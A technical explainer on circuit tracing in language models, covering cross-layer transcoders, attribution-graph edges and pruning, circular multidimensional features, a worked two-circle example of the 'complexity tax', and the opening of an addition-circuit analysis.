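# Multidimensional Features in Attribution Graphs and Circuit Tracing

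## Attribution graphs, latents and features with more than one dimension

Circuit tracing is a method for working out how a language model arrives at its next token, the word or piece of a word that it outputs. An analyst runs the model on one prompt, replaces part of the network with a stand-in built from simpler units, and draws the active units as an attribution graph, with arrows showing how one unit influences another. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to take trained networks apart into pieces people can understand. Most current work follows the version that Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic published in *Circuit Tracing* (2025).

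Each unit in an attribution graph carries a single number. This is enough for much of what a model represents. For example, a unit can stand for "basketball", and its number for how strongly the text evokes basketball. A day of the week or the number of characters so far on a line is harder to represent this way, because it has a value as well as a strength. Language models tend to arrange the values of such a variable along a curve, and a graph of single-number units then shows that one variable as many nodes.

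### From neurons to sparse dictionaries

A transformer, the architecture of current language models, keeps a vector called the residual stream for every token of the text. Each layer reads this vector and adds to it. Attention heads carry information from one token position to another. A head's QK (query-key) part determines which positions it reads from, and its OV (output-value) part determines what it copies from them. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers work on one position at a time and do most of the nonlinear computation.

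The obvious units to study are the neurons of the MLP layers, and they have disappointed researchers, because a single neuron often responds to many unrelated concepts. The usual explanation is superposition: a model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it smears each concept over many of them. A sparse dictionary is an attempt to undo the smearing. It is a separate network that rewrites an activation vector $h$ as a much longer list of numbers $z$, nearly all of them zero. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, write it as

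$$z = f(W_{\mathrm{enc}}h + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \tilde h' = W_{\mathrm{dec}}z + b_{\mathrm{dec}},$$

where the function $f$ rules out negative values. Each entry of $z$ is a latent. It has an encoder direction, which is the pattern it responds to, and a decoder direction, which is what it adds to the reconstruction when it is active. The list is often 32 times as long as $h$, or longer, and training pushes for an accurate reconstruction from few active latents.

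A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a dictionary that reconstructs its own input. A transcoder predicts the output of an MLP layer from that layer's input, so it can replace the MLP in the computation.

Most papers in this area call a latent a "feature", but it is useful to distinguish the two. A latent is a unit of the dictionary, and a feature is a property of the input that the model represents. One or more latents may describe a single feature.

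### The cross-layer transcoder

Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), in which a latent reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. With $x^{\ell}$ for the residual stream at layer $\ell$, the latent activations at that layer are

$$a^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}\left(W_{\mathrm{enc}}^{\ell}\,x^{\ell}\right),$$

where JumpReLU sets everything below a learned threshold to zero. The CLT's estimate of the MLP output $y^{\ell}$ collects contributions from all layers up to $\ell$:

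$$\hat y^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\mathrm{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\,a^{\ell'}.$$

Training minimizes the squared error $\|\hat y^{\ell} - y^{\ell}\|^2$, summed over layers, plus a sparsity penalty $\lambda \sum_{\ell}\sum_i \tanh(c\,\|W^{\ell}_{\mathrm{dec},i}\|\,a_i^{\ell})$. The tanh levels off for large inputs, so the penalty depends mainly on how many latents are active and much less on how strongly they activate.

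Cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) are useful because models often amplify the same information layer after layer, and a set of one-layer transcoders represents each repetition separately. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer graph had a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen latents, which the CLT collapsed into latents at layer 1. This makes the graph much easier to read, but it may also misrepresent the model. The per-layer graph showed Copenhagen and Denmark latents reinforcing one another in a chain, and Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that if the original network does that too, the CLT hides it.

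"Circuit Tracing: Revealing Computational Graphs in Language Models" trained cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) with up to 10 million latents for an 18-layer research model and up to 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku. In the largest runs, about 88 latents were active per token in the research model and 235 in Haiku, with normalized reconstruction errors of roughly 11.5% and 21.7%. Replacing all the MLPs with the CLT gives the replacement model. For the 18-layer network, the replacement model's top prediction matched the original's on half of the test prompts, which excluded prompts where the original was wrong or more than 80% confident.

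### The local replacement model and its edges

Agreement half of the time is too little to explain any particular output, so Ameisen and colleagues build a local replacement model for each prompt. They hold the attention patterns and normalization denominators at the values the original model computed on that prompt. They also add an error term at each layer and position, equal to whatever the CLT failed to reconstruct. All activations and outputs then match the original model's exactly.

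The two models match by construction, so the match is not evidence that they work in the same way. Testing that requires disturbing both models and comparing the changes. One layer after a disturbance, the changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. In a second check, across 20 prompts, the influence of one latent on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of switching the first latent off. These results suggest that the graphs are decent hypotheses about nearby steps but weaker ones about long chains.

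Freezing the attention patterns and normalization denominators makes the computation between latents linear. A latent's pre-activation, its value before the threshold, is the dot product of its encoder direction with the residual stream. The residual stream is a running sum of the token's embedding, the MLP outputs and the attention outputs. Each MLP output is now a sum of decoder vectors, scaled by latent activations, plus an error term. An attention head with a fixed pattern is a linear map, and normalization with a fixed denominator is division by a constant. The dot product therefore splits into one term per source, and these terms are the graph's edges.

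The graph has four kinds of node:

- active latents, one node for each latent at each token position where it is active;
- the embeddings of the prompt's tokens;
- the error terms;
- the output logits, the model's raw scores for candidate next tokens.

For a source latent $s$ and a target latent $t$ the edge is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\,w_{s \to t}, \qquad w_{s \to t} = \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} \left(W_{\mathrm{dec},s}^{\ell_s \to \ell}\right)^{\top} J_{\ell \to \ell_t}\,W_{\mathrm{enc},t}^{\ell_t}.$$

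Here $a_s$ is the source's activation, and the matrix $J$ combines every linear path from the source's position to the target's, through residual connections and frozen attention heads. The weight measures how well the output of $s$, after passing along these paths, aligns with the input that $t$ responds to. Error and embedding nodes have outgoing edges of the same form but no incoming edges.

The pre-activation of $t$ is the sum of its incoming edges,

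$$h_t = \sum_{s} A_{s \to t}.$$

Suppose one source has activation 2 and weight 0.6, giving an edge of 1.2, and another supplies an edge of −0.4. If nothing else feeds $t$, its pre-activation is 0.8, and the latent is active if its threshold is below 0.8. The edges add up to the full pre-activation, which makes these graphs more exact than earlier ones that estimated edges from gradients.

Part of $w_{s \to t}$, called the virtual weight, is the same on every prompt. It is the dot product of the target's encoder with the sum of the source's decoders in the layers between them, and it covers the direct route through the residual stream. Virtual weights describe connections across the whole model, but a large one doesn't always mean that one latent affects the other. Millions of latents share one residual stream, so two latents that are never active together can still have a large virtual weight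 between them. Ameisen and colleagues call this interference.

Freezing attention also means that the graph shows what a head moved but not why it attended where it did. For example, when a prompt mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt", the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku runs straight from the first "Sally" to the prediction "Sally" and omits the step that matches the second "Aunt" to the first. QK attribution is meant to fill this gap by splitting an attention score among pairs of latents.

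### Pruning and the two scores

A full attribution graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt. To cut it down, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute values of all edges and rescale them so that each node's incoming edges sum to one. Call the resulting matrix $\hat A$. The series

$$B = \hat A + \hat A^2 + \hat A^3 + \cdots = (I - \hat A)^{-1} - I$$

adds up the strength of all paths, of any length, between each pair of nodes. The entries for the output logits rank every node by its total influence on the prediction. The algorithm keeps the highest-ranked nodes until they account for about 80% of that influence, and then keeps the edges that carry about 98% of what remains. With these settings the number of nodes falls roughly tenfold and the number of edges roughly 500-fold. The thresholds are a matter of taste, as the paper admits.

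Two scores describe how much of the computation a graph explains. Every path that leads to a logit begins either at a token embedding or at an error node. The replacement score is the share of influence that begins at embeddings, and so passes through latents all the way:

$$\text{Replacement} = \sum_{e \in E} B_{t,e},$$

with $t$ for the target logit and $E$ for the set of embedding nodes. The completeness score is more forgiving. It takes, for each node $v$, the fraction $f_v$ of its input that comes from anything other than error nodes, and averages these fractions with weights given by each node's influence on the logit:

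$$\text{Completeness} = \frac{\sum_v B_{t,v}\,f_v}{\sum_v B_{t,v}}.$$

On one acronym prompt, pruning at a threshold of 0.95 left 236 nodes and a completeness of 0.87. The default threshold of 0.8 left 55 nodes and a completeness of 0.70, and a threshold of 0.7 left 27 nodes and a completeness of 0.58.

*Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports more recent scores for Qwen3-8B-Base, an open model with 8 billion parameters, averaged over 100 prompts. Its method fixes the number of active latents per token for the whole network and lets training distribute them over the layers. With 360 active latents, it scored 0.617 on replacement and 0.902 on completeness, compared with 0.589 and 0.897 for a JumpReLU CLT with 452. The JumpReLU version had the worst reconstruction of the four compared but the second-best replacement score. Zhuo and colleagues attribute this to its larger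 number of active latents, which gives influence more paths around the error nodes.

Both scores measure how much influence avoids the error nodes. Neither drops when a graph spreads one variable over ten latents, so a graph can be nearly complete by these measures and still split a curved feature into pieces.

### Software and open models in 2026

Anyone can now draw such graphs without access to Claude. Hanna and colleagues released circuit-tracer, an open-source library that finds, prunes and displays attribution graphs and lets the user change a latent's activation to test a hypothesis. It also runs behind Neuronpedia, a website where the user types a prompt and needs no code. The library paper reports tests on models of up to 14 billion parameters. The package page, PyPI's *circuit-tracer*, lists the following dictionaries:

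| Model | Dictionaries |
|---|---|
| Gemma-2 (2B) | per-layer transcoders; CLTs with 426,000 and 2.5 million latents |
| Llama-3.2 (1B) | per-layer transcoders; CLT |
| Qwen-3 (0.6B to 14B) | per-layer transcoders |
| GPT-OSS (20B) | CLT |
| Gemma-3 (270M to 27B) | per-layer transcoders, through an experimental backend |

Zhuo and colleagues have also released open CLT weights for Qwen3-8B-Base. CLTs remain rarer than per-layer transcoders because training them takes more compute. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training takes about 210 hours on an Nvidia H100 chip for 2 million latents on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, and about 3,800 hours for 5 million latents on the 9-billion-parameter version.

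In circuit-tracer's graphs, each dictionary node is a single latent. A user who thinks several latents belong together can merge them by hand in the interface into a supernode.

### Features that need more than one direction

The design of these dictionaries is based on the linear representation hypothesis. In its usual form, the hypothesis is that every feature lies along a single direction in activation space and that an activation is a sum of a few such features. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) dispute the first claim but keep the second in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*.

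Any two directions span a plane, so a definition of a multidimensional feature has to exclude planes that only combine two separate features. Engels and colleagues define a $d$-dimensional feature as a function that maps some of the possible inputs to points in $\mathbb{R}^d$. The feature is reducible if some rotation and shift of those points splits the coordinates into two parts, $a$ and $b$, that meet one of two conditions. Either the parts are statistically independent, so that $p(a,b) = p(a)\,p(b)$, or the feature is a mixture, in which some inputs vary only $a$ while $b$ stays fixed, and the remaining inputs form a separate group. Latitude and longitude might be an example of independence, and a code with a separate direction for each breed of dog is a mixture. A feature that can't be split in either way is irreducible, and an irreducible feature with two or more dimensions counts as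 multidimensional.

The standard example of a multidimensional feature is the days of the week, arranged in order around a circle with Sunday next to Monday. The two coordinates are far from independent, however the circle is rotated, because a day's horizontal coordinate nearly determines its vertical one. The feature is also not a mixture, because a mixture would need many of the points to lie on one straight line, and a line meets a circle at most twice.

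Real activations are noisy, so Engels and colleagues replaced the yes-or-no definition with two measurements. The separability index is the smallest mutual information between the two parts over all rotations, and it is near zero for a feature that splits into independent parts. The $\epsilon$-mixture index is the largest share of points that fit into one thin straight band, and it is high for mixtures. To find candidate features, they grouped the latents of SAEs for GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, two open language models, by the similarity of their decoder directions. They then reconstructed the activations from one group at a time and examined the resulting shapes. The weekday group had a higher separability index and a lower mixture index than typical groups. In layer 7 of GPT-2-small, the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century lay in order around circles. Mistral 7B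 also had circles for days and months.

Seeing a circle in a plot of a model's hidden states does not prove that the model uses it. Engels and colleagues tested whether it does with modular arithmetic on days of the week, where counting past Sunday returns to Monday. When they changed the hidden states of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B along the circle, the outputs changed as they predicted.

### Rays, curves and two meanings of dimension

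A feature manifold is the curve or surface that a feature traces in activation space as its value changes. For the weekday, it is a circle. "Manifold" has a strict definition in geometry, and Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) warn in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* that nobody has shown that real representations satisfy it. They use the word for curved, low-dimensional structures on which activations appear to lie. Their caution is fair for weekdays, because seven points are too few to establish a curve. Better evidence comes from activations between those points. When Bhalla and colleagues gradually moved activations in Llama 3.1 8B from the average position of "Wednesday" to that of "Thursday", the probabilities of the output tokens shifted smoothly.

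A manifold has an intrinsic dimension and an extrinsic dimension. The intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to say where on the manifold a point lies. On a circle an angle is enough, so the intrinsic dimension is 1. The extrinsic dimension is that of the flat space that contains the manifold, which for a circle is 2. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026), a study of how Claude 3.5 Haiku counts characters, finds that the model represents whole numbers from 1 to $N$ along a curve of intrinsic dimension 1 inside a subspace of dimension $d$, with $1 < d \ll N$. Giving every number its own direction would waste space. Neighbouring numbers would be too hard to tell apart along a single direction, so the curve bends through a few extra dimensions to keep them distinct.

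Bhalla and colleagues write the general picture as a sum over the few features present in an input,

$$x = \sum_{i \in S} f_i(m_i), \qquad m_i \in \mathcal{M}_i,$$

where $\mathcal{M}_i$ is the manifold of feature $i$, the point $m_i$ is its current value and $f_i$ places that point in activation space. If every manifold is a ray, a half-line from the origin in a fixed direction, the formula turns back into the linear representation hypothesis. They offer it as a working model and make no claim that networks obey it.

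A latent can express only a ray, which is one direction with a strength of zero or more. A curved feature can also vary in strength, as Gurnee and colleagues point out, so its activations fill the surface that the curve sweeps out as it shrinks toward the origin. Strength and position are then separate quantities. *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2025) defines them separately. If a text involves colour, one function gives the degree to which colour is present, and another gives the hue, saturation and lightness.

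### One number for a position

Each node in an attribution graph can represent only one of these quantities. A latent's activation is a single non-negative number, which in a CLT scales the latent's decoder vectors at every later layer. Raising this number moves the model's activation vector further along a fixed direction, but no change to it can move the vector around the circle from Wednesday to Thursday.

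The dictionary handles this by using more latents, and Engels and colleagues explain why it uses so many. Two latents could in principle span the plane of a two-dimensional feature, but both would have to be active together much of the time, because a feature that needed only one of them at a time would be a mixture and therefore reducible. The sparsity penalty increases with each active latent. Learning a larger set of latents, with decoders pointing at different parts of the plane, gives a lower penalty because few need to be active for any one input.

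A weekday could be represented by one latent whose decoder points at Wednesday and another whose decoder points at Thursday. Only the ratio of their activations encodes a position between the two days. The two latents appear in the graph as separate nodes, each with its own edges, and neither the nodes nor the edges show that the latents are neighbours on one circle. On a prompt about Saturday a different pair appears, so an analyst who compares the two graphs finds no node in common, although the model may be using the same circle in the same way. Gurnee and colleagues call the burden of these extra pieces a complexity tax.

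## What a curved feature costs in nodes and edges, in theory

Gurnee and colleagues named the complexity tax but did not quantify it. A small example, constructed for this report, shows where the extra nodes and edges come from and when they matter. Its numbers come from trigonometry, not from measurements of a real model.

### Two circles and a quarter turn

Suppose a model represents one variable on a circle at an early layer and a second variable on another circle at a later layer. A linear map $R$ maps the first circle onto the second with a 90° rotation. For example, the first variable could be the current time on a 12-hour clock, and the second could be the time three hours later.

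Twelve latents tile each circle, one for every 30°, or one for every hour. All their directions have length 1. If source latent $i$ has its decoder at angle $\theta_i$ and target latent $j$ has its encoder at angle $\theta_j$, the weight between them is

$$V_{ji} = \cos(\theta_j - \theta_i - 90^\circ).$$

These 12 × 12 = 144 weights form a matrix of rank 2, because the cosine of a difference expands into two products, $\cos(\theta_j - 90^\circ)\cos\theta_i + \sin(\theta_j - 90^\circ)\sin\theta_i$. Once the positions of the latents are known, a single angle determines every entry.

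Now put the first variable at 40°, or twenty past one. Assume that the dictionary uses the two nearest latents, at 30° and 60°, and gives them the activations that rebuild the point exactly:

$$a_{30} = \frac{\sin 20^\circ}{\sin 30^\circ} = 0.684, \qquad a_{60} = \frac{\sin 10^\circ}{\sin 30^\circ} = 0.347.$$

The second variable is then at 130°. Each target latent's pre-activation is the cosine of its distance from that angle. With a firing threshold of cos 30°, about 0.866, only target latents less than 30° away fire, which leaves those at 120° and 150°. Four edges supply their input:

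| Source latent | Edge to the 120° latent | Edge to the 150° latent |
|---|---|---|
| 30° | 0.684 | 0.592 |
| 60° | 0.301 | 0.347 |
| Sum (pre-activation) | 0.985 | 0.940 |

The attribution graph represents one variable's effect on another with four nodes and four edges. (The last column is off by one in the final digit because of rounding.)

### What a single number per edge leaves out

The obvious simplification is to merge each pair of latents into a supernode and add up the edges between the two supernodes. The total is 0.985 + 0.940 = 1.925. If the first variable moves to 50°, the two source latents swap activations and the two target latents swap inputs, so the total is 1.925 again. For any position $\varphi$ between 30° and 60° it is

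$$\cos(\varphi - 30^\circ) + \cos(60^\circ - \varphi) = 2\cos 15^\circ \cos(\varphi - 45^\circ),$$

which stays between 1.866 and 1.932. The other eleven stretches of the circle give the same values. A map that turned the circle by 60°, or did not turn it at all, would also give 1.925.

The scalar edge is therefore good evidence that the first variable drives the second, but it contains almost no information about which value of the first maps to which value of the second. Combining the edges between supernodes does not recover this mapping. Ameisen and colleagues compute a supernode edge by summing the edges into each target latent, then taking a weighted average over the targets. With equal weights and the raw edges above, this gives 0.962 at both 40° and 50°.

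A scalar edge is enough for some groups of latents. When Ameisen and colleagues traced how a model completes an acronym for "The National Digital Analytics Group", three latents were active on "Digital", each responding to the word in different cases and contexts. Only the initial "D" mattered for the acronym, and all three latents had positive edges to the same later nodes, so adding their edges loses nothing relevant to that prompt. Adding edges becomes a problem when the differences among the latents are the information being passed on, as they are on a circle.

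### What a vector-valued node needs

To keep the position, a node has to carry a point in the plane, and the edge has to map one point to another. In the example, the source node's value is $x = (\cos 40^\circ, \sin 40^\circ) = (0.766, 0.643)$, and the edge is the matrix

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad y = Mx = (-0.643, 0.766).$$

The result is the point at 130°. The same matrix works for a source at 50°, at 200° or anywhere else.

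A CLT makes this slightly harder, because each latent has a separate decoder for every later layer. Let $c_i$ be the coordinates of latent $i$ within the group, so that the node's value is $x = \sum_i a_i c_i$. These coordinates are sufficient only if they describe the latents' decoders at every layer, meaning that the decoder of latent $i$ at layer $\ell$ equals $U^{\ell} c_i$ for some matrix $U^{\ell}$ shared by the group. The edge is then

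$$M = \sum_{\ell} P\,J_{\ell \to \ell_t}^{\top}\,U^{\ell},$$

where $J$ is the same matrix of frozen paths as in the scalar edge formula and $P$ reads off the target's coordinates. If the decoders form a circle at one layer and scatter at the next, two coordinates are too few.

Attribution graphs keep the useful property of additivity when matrix edges replace scalar ones. Scalar edges into a target sum to its pre-activation, and the contributions through matrix edges sum to its vector, $y = \sum_s M_s x_s$, where the sources $s$ include error terms.

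Pruning is more awkward, because it requires a single number to rank each edge. A natural choice is the part of each contribution that points along the target's final vector, since those parts add up to its length, but this ranking could easily discard an edge that adjusts the target's position. Suppose one source contributes a vector of length 1 and a second contributes a vector of length 0.2 at right angles to it. The second source turns the target by about 11°, a third of the way from one latent to the next, but supplies only 4% of the length.

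A matrix edge also isn't necessarily simple. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, ten latents in a six-dimensional subspace represent the number of characters on a line. Two such sets of latents would have 100 virtual weights between them, while a matrix between two six-dimensional subspaces has 36 entries. Unless the matrix has some simple form, it reduces the number of values by less than a factor of three.

Gurnee and colleagues construct a curve that a linear map can slide along itself. They place $n$ points from a circle in $n$ dimensions, so that each is similar to its neighbours and orthogonal to distant points, and then keep only the $k$ directions that best preserve these similarities. Moving every point to the place of the next one only permutes the coordinates in the original space, which leaves the pattern of similarities unchanged. The move therefore carries over to the $k$-dimensional space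 as a linear map that slides the curve along itself, and all $k^2$ entries of that map depend on a single number, the size of the shift. An arbitrary curve that bends as sharply generally has no such map, so the single angle in the two-circle example is a favourable case.

### Where thresholds break the linear picture

Everything so far concerns pre-activations, which are linear in the source's activations. A latent's threshold applies after this linear step and affects the example in two ways.

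Changing only the strength of the source point can change which nodes an analyst sees. If the point stays at 40° but its strength halves, the two target inputs fall to 0.492 and 0.470, both below the threshold, so no target latent fires. The matrix edge, by contrast, predicts a point at 130° with half the length. If the strength instead doubles, the latents at 90° and 180° also pass the threshold, so four target latents fire and the number of edges rises from four to eight.

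The position on the circle is also distorted. Suppose the target latents' decoders point in the same directions as their encoders. JumpReLU passes on the full value of any activation above the threshold, so the two active latents add up to $0.985\,u(120^\circ) + 0.940\,u(150^\circ)$, where $u(\theta)$ is the unit vector at angle $\theta$. That sum points to 134.6° instead of 130° and has length 1.86 instead of 1. For a source at 50°, the sum points to 135.4° instead of 140°, so two inputs 10° apart produce outputs less than 1° apart. Using a bias to subtract the threshold from each activation would place the first point closer to its target, at about 131.4°, but with a much smaller length.

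No choice of decoders can repair this exactly all the way around the circle. For an exact reconstruction, the decoder of the 120° latent would have to point at 60° when that latent fires with the 150° latent, but at 180° when it fires with the 90° latent. The source activations assumed at the start, 0.684 and 0.347, are therefore idealized, and a real encoder that takes one dot product and applies one threshold can only approximate them.

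The position can still be recovered from the two target pre-activations, because two measurements along different directions determine a point in a plane. A vector-valued node built after training can therefore hold the correct point if the encoders are used to solve for that point. But when the original latents' thresholds determine what reaches the next layer, the matrix describes the replacement model only between one threshold and the next. A dictionary whose units are whole subspaces could avoid part of the problem by applying its threshold to the vector's length, so that the same threshold applies at every position.

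### A small cost on one prompt, a large one across prompts

The costs of the three descriptions of the two circles compare as follows:

| Description | Nodes, one prompt | Edges, one prompt | Nodes, all prompts | Weights, all prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single latents | 4 | 4 | 24 | 144 |
| Supernodes with scalar edges | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1, without the position |
| Vector-valued nodes | 2 | 1 matrix | 2 | 1 matrix, set by one angle |

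On a single prompt, the single-latent graph has two more nodes and three more edges than it needs, which is manageable. With labels such as "around 30°" and "around 120°", an analyst can also see the mapping for that stretch of the circle. Showing that the same mapping holds around the whole circle takes at least one prompt for each of the twelve stretches.

Finer tiling widens the gap because the number of prompt-independent weights grows with the square of the number of latents. If 24 latents cover each circle and only the nearest two fire, one prompt still shows four edges, but the number of weights rises to 576. The geometric description is less compact than the table suggests if the latents are kept as well. Rebuilding the 144 weights then requires the positions of all 24 latents, 12 on each circle, plus the angle, though these 25 numbers are still far fewer than 144.

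Longer computations also add more nodes and edges. Four circles in a row would give 8 nodes, 12 edges and 16 paths from the first circle to the last, whereas vector-valued nodes would give one path with three edges. A variable that the model tracks at every token also adds its extra nodes at every token.

The prompt-independent weights also suffer from interference, because most of them are never used. In the example, each source latent is only ever active together with three of the twelve target latents, so only 36 of the 144 weights ever carry an effect. Of the other 108, 60 are negative, 24 are zero and 24 equal 0.5. The weights of 0.5 look like ordinary connections to anyone who reads only the weight matrix.

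Ameisen and colleagues found the same pattern at scale in their 18-layer research model. Even among the very largest positive virtual weights, a significant share connected latents that never fired together in a sample of about 150 million tokens. Their remedy is to multiply each weight by a measure of how often and how strongly the two latents are active together:

$$V^{\mathrm{TWERA}}_{st} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_t a_s]}{\mathbb{E}[a_t]}\,V_{st}.$$

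They call the result target-weighted expected residual attribution (TWERA). After this correction, many more of a latent's top connections made sense. They caution that TWERA handles inhibition poorly and that, besides removing spurious connections, it changes which of the others look important.

TWERA can also hide the low-rank structure of a curved feature's weights. If all positions on the first circle are equally common, TWERA sets the 108 unused weights to zero and leaves a band of 36, which raises the matrix's rank from 2 to 12. A researcher who used low rank as a sign that two groups of latents share a simple geometric relation would find that sign in the raw weights but miss it in the corrected ones, so it makes sense to test for such structure before filtering by co-activation.

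### How this compares with published graphs

The largest CLTs of Ameisen and colleagues have 88 active latents per token in the research model and 235 in Claude 3.5 Haiku. A 20-token prompt would therefore give roughly 1,800 latent nodes in the research model and 4,700 in Haiku before pruning. One extra latent for one curved variable is negligible at that size.

The extra nodes are more noticeable after pruning. On the acronym prompt that Ameisen and colleagues pruned at several thresholds, the graph shrank from 236 nodes to 27, with 55 at the default setting. If the 55-node graph contained five curved variables, each split between two latents at one position, merging each pair would leave 50 nodes. Lowering the pruning threshold from 0.8 to 0.7 removes 28 nodes, although it also lowers completeness by 0.12. The choice of threshold affects the size of a single graph much more than a handful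 of split variables would.

Pruning can also distort a split variable in a way that the node count does not show. In the two-circle example, the 60° source latent supplies 31% of the input to one target latent and 37% to the other. An algorithm that ranks latents individually may keep the 30° latent and drop the 60° one. The graph would then be smaller but would show the source at 30° instead of 40°.

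Attribution graphs of ordinary size are hard to read, and curved features are only one possible cause. Ameisen and colleagues describe pruned graphs with hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. Dictionaries also split features that have no obvious geometry. When they wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during", Ameisen and colleagues found no latent active on all twelve, and the latents became less general as the dictionary grew. An analyst comparing these prompts would face much the same problem as on the circle, but a vector-valued node would help only if the many "during" latents lay on a low-dimensional surface.

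The numbers are larger for connections that hold across prompts. Ameisen and colleagues identified 2,931 latents that are prominent on two-digit addition in their research model, which can form up to about 4.3 million pairs for this one narrow task. They could interpret most of the connections within such a restricted set, but found prompt-independent connections rather difficult to understand in general. The example predicts that geometry saves the most on prompt-independent connections, but interference also makes the geometry hardest to see there.

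Graphs for other kinds of model can be even larger. *DifFRACT* (2026) traces circuits in diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, and reports a median of 10,356 nodes for one class of target. The method merges all nodes that represent the same latent at different positions, adds up their attributions, and keeps a map of where the latent was active and how strongly. This is a partial precedent for a node that stores more than a single strength, although the edges are still scalars and the method merges copies of one latent rather than neighbouring latents on a curve.

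### The complexity tax and the case for paying it

Gurnee and colleagues base their argument on what they call the duality of features and geometry. A model's representation of a character count can be described by which latents are active and how strongly, or as a point on a curve. Both descriptions are correct, up to reconstruction error. The latent description breaks the computation into many small interactions, while the geometric one can express it as one movement of the curve. The tax is the extra complexity that remains when an analyst stops at the latent description and understands the model "in a needlessly complicated way".

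The discrete description is still correct despite this argument. In the two-circle example, all four edges and all 144 weights are accurate. Gurnee and colleagues call it a "very non-trivial victory" to obtain any true and understandable description, and dictionary learning finds one without researchers having to specify what to look for. Their own project is good evidence that this is useful. They first tried to study line breaking with only probes and targeted interventions, and made little progress. They had not realized that the model represents the current character count separately from the line width, they did not expect to find the width only at newline tokens, and they began with probes that assumed a single direction. They learned from the latents which variables existed and where to look.

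The geometric description takes a lot of researcher time, and it is straightforward only when someone can name the variable and assign it values. A short program can count the characters on a line, but nobody has a comparable scale for, say, the tone of a refusal. Gurnee and colleagues used geometry for the counting steps and relied on latents alone for the more semantic ones. They describe their result as an existence proof more than a general recipe and ask for methods that find such structures automatically. They also mention other ways to reduce the added complexity, such as hierarchical representations and large-scale structure in the prompt-independent weights.

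The strength of the argument depends on the question. If someone wants to know why a model produced one token, the time needed to find a manifold is hard to justify, because the two-circle example suggests that the graph has only a few extra nodes without it. Finding the manifold is easier to justify when the goal is to understand what a mechanism does on all inputs, since a list of 144 weights is a poor substitute for the description "adds three hours".

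It is unclear how large the saving is in a real model. Gurnee and colleagues do not count the nodes or edges that their manifolds save, and no other study appears to have published such a count. Their character-count feature gives a rough idea. Two or three of its ten latents are active at a time, so replacing them with a single node would save one or two nodes per token on one prompt, and nine in a description that covers all prompts. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026), which automates the grouping of nodes into supernodes, compares graphs built from neurons with graphs built from transcoder latents on prompts about capitals. It presents this as a first step towards systematic comparison and does not cover manifolds. A useful measurement would compare the sizes of single-latent and vector-valued graphs for the same prompts, at equal accuracy under interventions.

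### Whether transcoders already save nodes by merging neurons

Transcoder graphs might already be compact for a different reason. If several neurons together represent one concept, a transcoder can replace them with a single latent, so the graph has fewer nodes than a neuron graph. Recent evidence supports this explanation for some latents, but not in general.

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) examined 13 open-source transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. Its clearest example of merging is a prompt asking for a translation of the Russian word for "red". Gemma 3 4B activated three neurons in layer 22, which each also respond to unrelated things. The transcoder's latents mixed two to four neurons, and some were specific to red. Shabalin and Piotrowski treat this as preliminary evidence that transcoders can separate meanings that neurons combine.

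Most of their results suggest otherwise. They counted latents whose encoder and decoder both closely match a single neuron. In the later layers, such latents account for roughly half of all activations, with wide variation among transcoders, and at least 38% of the nodes in the attribution graphs that Shabalin and Piotrowski generated. A latent that copies one neuron saves no nodes. Merging could save more nodes in early layers, where at most a third of the nodes match a single neuron.

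Results on the compactness of the graphs are also mixed. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared replacement scores at equal numbers of active units per token. In the practical range of 10 to 100 units, graphs from Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's set of published dictionaries, scored higher than graphs drawn from neurons, but graphs from transcoders that keep a fixed number of latents active did not. In CLTs, much of the reduction in graph size comes from merging across layers instead of across neurons. In Ameisen and colleagues' example, the average path from the prompt to the output was 2.3 steps with a CLT and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders.

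Merged latents may also not reflect what the model does. Shabalin and Piotrowski measured how well a transcoder reproduces an MLP layer's response to small changes in its input. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the full transcoder had an alignment of about 0.3 with the layer. The latents that match single neurons had the same alignment on their own, while the remaining latents had only about 0.05. The measurement covers only small changes, and most of the tests used per-layer transcoders, so it doesn't establish whether the same is true of CLTs. But if the result holds more widely, merging neurons makes a graph smaller and somewhat less accurate.

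Merging neurons into one direction would not remove the complexity tax, because a single latent still cannot represent movement around a circle. In layer 20 of Gemma 3 4B, seven of the eight cleanest latents for position in a line each track one neuron's response. The division into pieces seems to be present in the model's neurons in that layer, and the transcoder largely copies it.

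## Arithmetic circuits traced with single-latent nodes

Addition is a good test case for single-latent graphs because there are only 10,000 addition problems with two numbers from 0 to 99, so an analyst can check every latent on every input. Ameisen and colleagues plotted each latent's activation over all of them, with the first number on one axis and the second on the other. The plot describes the latent completely within this domain. Diagonal lines mean that the latent responds to the total, and a regular grid means that it responds to final digits.

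### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

On the prompt "calc: 36+59=", the latents in Haiku's graph have three roles. Add latents respond to one of the two numbers, for example to any number that ends in 6 or is close to 30. Lookup-table latents respond to a combination of the two. For example, the "_6 + _9" latent fires when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. Sum latents respond to the total, for example when it ends in 5.

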